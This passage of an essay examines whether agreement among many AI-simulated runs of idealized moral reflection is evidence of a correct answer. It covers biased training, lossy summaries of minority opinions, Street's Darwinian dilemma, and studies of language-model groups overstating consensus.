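| Two with independent cores | 0.04 | 25 | 0.96 |
| Two that also share an assumption | 0.136 | 7.4 | 0.88 |
| Three that also share it | 0.107 | 9.3 | 0.90 |

The limit stays below 10 no matter how many procedures share that assumption. The programmers would gain more from checking the assumption than from building a fourth procedure.

### A model trained to favour one moral outlook

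One biased model could produce all 200 answers. Suppose, for example, that its training favoured judging every policy by how much suffering it prevents. The AI simulates reflection in rounds. In each round, 10% of the people who oppose helping wild animals change their minds, but only 1% of the supporters do. These rates come from the model's training, not from anything about the people it simulates.

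| Support at the start | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 91% |
| 50% | 78% | 91% |
| 90% | 91% | 91% |

After 50 rounds, the starting population makes almost no difference. If the training had favoured the opposite outlook and reversed the two rates, support would have ended at 9% in every population, and the 200 runs would have agreed on "no". Longer reflection makes the runs agree more closely, but it also increases the bias's effect on the result.

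An accurate simulation could produce the same table. If the arguments for helping wild animals are better and real people would gradually recognise this, support would also converge on a high figure from every starting point. Since good arguments and biased training would both produce this convergence, we can't tell from the runs which one caused it.

Choosing people from more countries might not remove the bias. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training mostly on English text can skew models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and that this bias may persist in multilingual settings. The AI might start the simulated people in the Peruvian sample with Peruvian opinions, but then have them reflect on those opinions as Westerners would.

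### A summary that removes dissent

A fault can also enter after the reflection has finished, because an AI that simulates thousands of people has to summarize their views, and summaries can lose minority opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on ten public questions, with 300 people's written opinions on each. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. Unusual opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, whereas the gap for randomly chosen opinions was about 0.001. The gap for unusual opinions was similar across all 18 models, between 0.031 and 0.040.

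The study also tested, for two of the models, whether an opinion's position in the list affected how well the summary represented it, and found no consistent effect. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study as evidence that order does matter, which contradicts the result of that test. A researcher who only shuffled the opinions would have judged the summaries robust and missed the loss of minority views, and switching between the 18 models wouldn't have exposed it either.

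The study also has a common core, because one model scored every summary, and its scores correlated only at about 0.48 with human ratings. If that model is worse at recognizing unusual opinions in a summary, it would make all 18 summarizers look biased. But scores were also lower for people who said their own opinion was a minority one, and the automatic method had not classed most of their opinions as unusual.

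A gap of 0.036 is small, but an extrapolation might summarize its own summaries many times. Suppose that 30% of the simulated people say "no", and that each summary multiplies the odds of their view by 0.8. Their apparent share falls to 12% after five summaries and 4% after ten. If the test for sameness counts anything under 5% dissent as "yes", the answer after ten summaries leaves out a view that 30% of the people still hold. The same happens for any starting population with up to 33% dissent, whatever the wording or order, so all of these runs agree even though none of the simulated people have changed their minds.

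### What would make the answer correct

These calculations assume that "yes" can be right or wrong, but philosophers disagree about what would make it right. Realists about value hold that some value claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or would think after reflection. For a realist, an extrapolation may or may not detect the truth, so agreement among its runs is fallible evidence that the answer is right.

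Agreement is stronger evidence when people who began with very different values reach a conclusion that few of them found natural. If simulated people from every population come to care about wild animals they had ignored, their original prejudices don't explain the agreement well. The realist can suggest that they recognized something true.

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues that all human beings may share a source of error in their value judgments. Natural selection favoured ancestors who valued their own survival, put their children before strangers and returned favours. If selection had no connection with the truth about value, it shaped our judgments regardless of whether they were true. Reflection cannot correct the resulting errors, because people can test a value judgment only against their other value judgments, which Street compares to "sorting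 through contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

A realist could answer that selection favoured people who recognized true values. Street replies with a simpler biological explanation. People who judged that they should care for their children left more descendants because they acted on that judgment, whether or not it was true.

On Street's argument, human evolution is part of the common core, since every starting population is human. If there is a 0.9 chance that evolution would have led everyone to the same answer regardless of the truth, agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by at most about 1.1. The 0.9 figure is more plausible for the duty to care for one's children than for a duty to help wild animals, which has no obvious selective advantage.

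Realists have replied in several ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a connection between moral attitudes and moral facts are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, takes one normative claim and argues that realists can deny the connection if the claim is true and accept it if the claim is false, so the dilemma adds nothing to their existing doubts. According to *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a seminar handout, a common response is that the argument would also refute realism about reasons for belief, which many find harder to give up. Street thinks the argument does extend to reasons for belief. If these replies succeed, a realist can use a lower value of s, but the replies do not show how low it should be.

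The alternative is that the procedure itself defines the answer. Street describes a view of this kind, on which a judgment about a person's reasons is true if it would be among her judgments in reflective equilibrium. Evolution then supplies her starting judgments, and there is no independent truth that they could fail to match. She can still make mistakes. For example, her judgment that outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if she would give it up after checking it against the rest of her values.

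On this view, agreement among the 200 runs shows that the answer is well defined, but the choice of procedure remains in doubt. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. All 200 runs may end in egoism if ideal conditions include reading everything, or in altruism if they exclude the novel. The runs would agree in either case, and the programmers still would not know whether to include the novel.

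They cannot settle the matter by asking the extrapolated people whether they approve of the procedure. The egoists will probably be glad they read the novel. Carlsmith points out that someone who brainwashed a person could probably make her regard the brainwashing as an insight, so self-approval is too easy to produce to be a good test.

In 2005, the philosopher David Enoch raised a more basic objection. He asked why we should idealize people's responses at all if those responses determine what is valuable. We replace a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would not have that reason to improve it.

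Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers Enoch's objection with a test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order, so that leftover toothpaste does not always spoil the same one. They want her preference to respond to what each flavour is really like, and they can want this without believing in a best flavour that is independent of her tastes. Enoch defends his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

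Sobel's example shows how perturbed runs can be useful even if no independent truth exists. If the taster's favourite changes with the order of the samples, something besides the flavour is affecting her choice. But if the testers make her use the same strong mouthwash before every sample, she may choose the same distorted favourite in every order.

Even if the procedure defines the answer, the ideal procedure is distinct from the AI's version of it. If value is whatever real people would conclude after ideal reflection, the 200 runs are only predictions of that conclusion, and a faulty model of people could make them all wrong. The limits of 5, 25 and 7 then apply to the accuracy of the prediction. The programmers could avoid this by defining value as whatever their AI outputs, but then nobody else would have much reason to care about the output.

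Carlsmith's essay also gives a reason to hope that very different procedures converge, since the choice between them would then matter less. Even partial agreement could be useful. If no plausible idealized version of a person wants to devote her resources to eating bricks, doing so would be a mistake for her, even if those versions disagree about everything else. But Carlsmith adds that a person may reject even a unanimous answer, because what her idealized selves would want is a fact about them, and she still has to decide how to respond to it.

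### Tests that could expose a shared flaw

The programmers can test for a shared flaw by changing one part of the core and nothing else. They might replace majority rule with a rule that requires 80% support, or leave one experience out of the ideal conditions. If the answer changes, it depended on that part. However, they can change only the assumptions they have noticed, and they can't infer from a different answer which version of the core is right. Someone who thinks the procedure defines the answer can also object that redefining the ideal conditions changes the question.

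Using separately built models changes many assumptions at once, including some that nobody has noticed. But separately trained models often give the same wrong answers, and all 18 summarizers under-represented unusual opinions. A more targeted test would train two copies of one model towards opposite moral outlooks. If each copy's 200 runs match the outlook it was trained towards, the agreement within each set comes from that training and is not evidence about wild animals. If both copies reach the same answer, that kind of training probably did not decide it, but the text they both learned from still could have.

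Planting known errors tests whether comparing perturbed runs can reveal flaws. Suppose the programmers give each of ten copies of the AI a different bias, and the runs disagree for only two of the copies. Agreement would then be weak evidence that the original AI is unbiased, since eight of the ten biases also produced agreement. The programmers could also insert a rare but clear objection into the simulated people's opinions and check whether it reaches the final summary. However, planted errors may be cruder than real ones, and they cover only the kinds of flaw that someone has thought of.

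Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared simulated groups with real ones on the Wason task, which has a known answer. In this task, people decide which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule. Shao replayed 100 recorded group discussions with language-model agents, giving each agent the answer that one participant had chosen before the discussion.

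Of the 45 groups in which every human participant spoke, 51% ended in full agreement. When Shao replayed these groups, the model agreed in 85% of cases in its chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. But across all the groups, the human rate ranges from 24% to 57%, depending on how Shao counted people who stayed silent or never submitted a final answer.

Shao also ran a version in which the agents could not see each other's messages. Full agreement fell to 31% in chat mode but was still 91% in reasoning mode. The reasoning agents had started with different answers and could not persuade each other, so most of their agreement must have come from the model they shared. Here the common core nearly erased the differences between starting points, as the biased training did in the example above. Agreement that comes from a shared model can still be correct. In the main experiment, where the agents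 could see each other's messages, 84% of the reasoning groups agreed on the correct cards and only 12% on wrong ones.

Shao then replaced the task's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic the same. The reasoning groups agreed fully 99% of the time, but they agreed on the correct answer only 25% of the time and on a wrong one 74% of the time. Measuring only agreement would have shown almost no change. The new wording also made the rule less natural, so losing a familiar answer may not be the only cause of the errors.

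Testing a procedure on questions with known answers can reveal errors that agreement hides, but a procedure that solves logic puzzles may still be bad at moral reflection. Carlsmith considers choosing whichever method of reflection works best in fields where we can check the results, such as physics, and asks why we should use the same method for values if there is no independent truth about them. A realist has a better reason to use it, but would still need evidence that a method that works in those fields also works for values.

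Comparing an extrapolation with real deliberation can address the right subject, but real people do not reflect under ideal conditions. If the extrapolation differs from what a citizens' assembly decides, the AI may have improved on the assembly or misrepresented its members. The programmers could reduce this ambiguity by testing short-term predictions, such as what a group will think after a month of study.

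Short comparisons can miss a bias that builds up slowly. In the example of biased training, one round of reflection raises support from 50% to 54.5%. If real people would have stayed at 50%, a survey of 100 people, with a sampling error of about 5 points, could easily miss the difference. After 50 rounds, the same bias raises support to 91%.

### Why disagreement can be more informative

Suppose instead that 150 runs end in "yes" and 50 in "no", and that in all 50 "no" runs people heard an argument for leaving nature alone before they heard anything about suffering. The programmers now know that the order of these arguments matters, a lead they would not have had from 200 identical answers. They can investigate whether people learned something relevant from the earlier argument or merely became less willing to listen to the later one.

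Disagreement also rules out a kind of fault that agreement makes more likely. With s = 0.2 and even odds that "yes" is correct, the probability that a fault in the core forces every run to "yes" rises from 0.2 to 0.33 after a unanimous "yes", because such a fault guarantees that result. A single "no" rules out that fault but not a weaker one that pushes most runs towards "yes", so the 150 runs in the majority may still be wrong.

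The programmers should repeat some runs with the same settings before they interpret a split. If these identical runs also divide three to one, the cause is randomness in the procedure, not the order of the arguments.

A split may also be the correct result, because people's values might still differ after ideal reflection. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes publicly written rules for AI models, with a minority formulation recorded beside the main one when disagreement persists after informed deliberation. Both formulations would have the same standing, and a later revision could make the minority version the main one. An extrapolation could report its results in the same way, as long as it recorded the dissent before summarizing.
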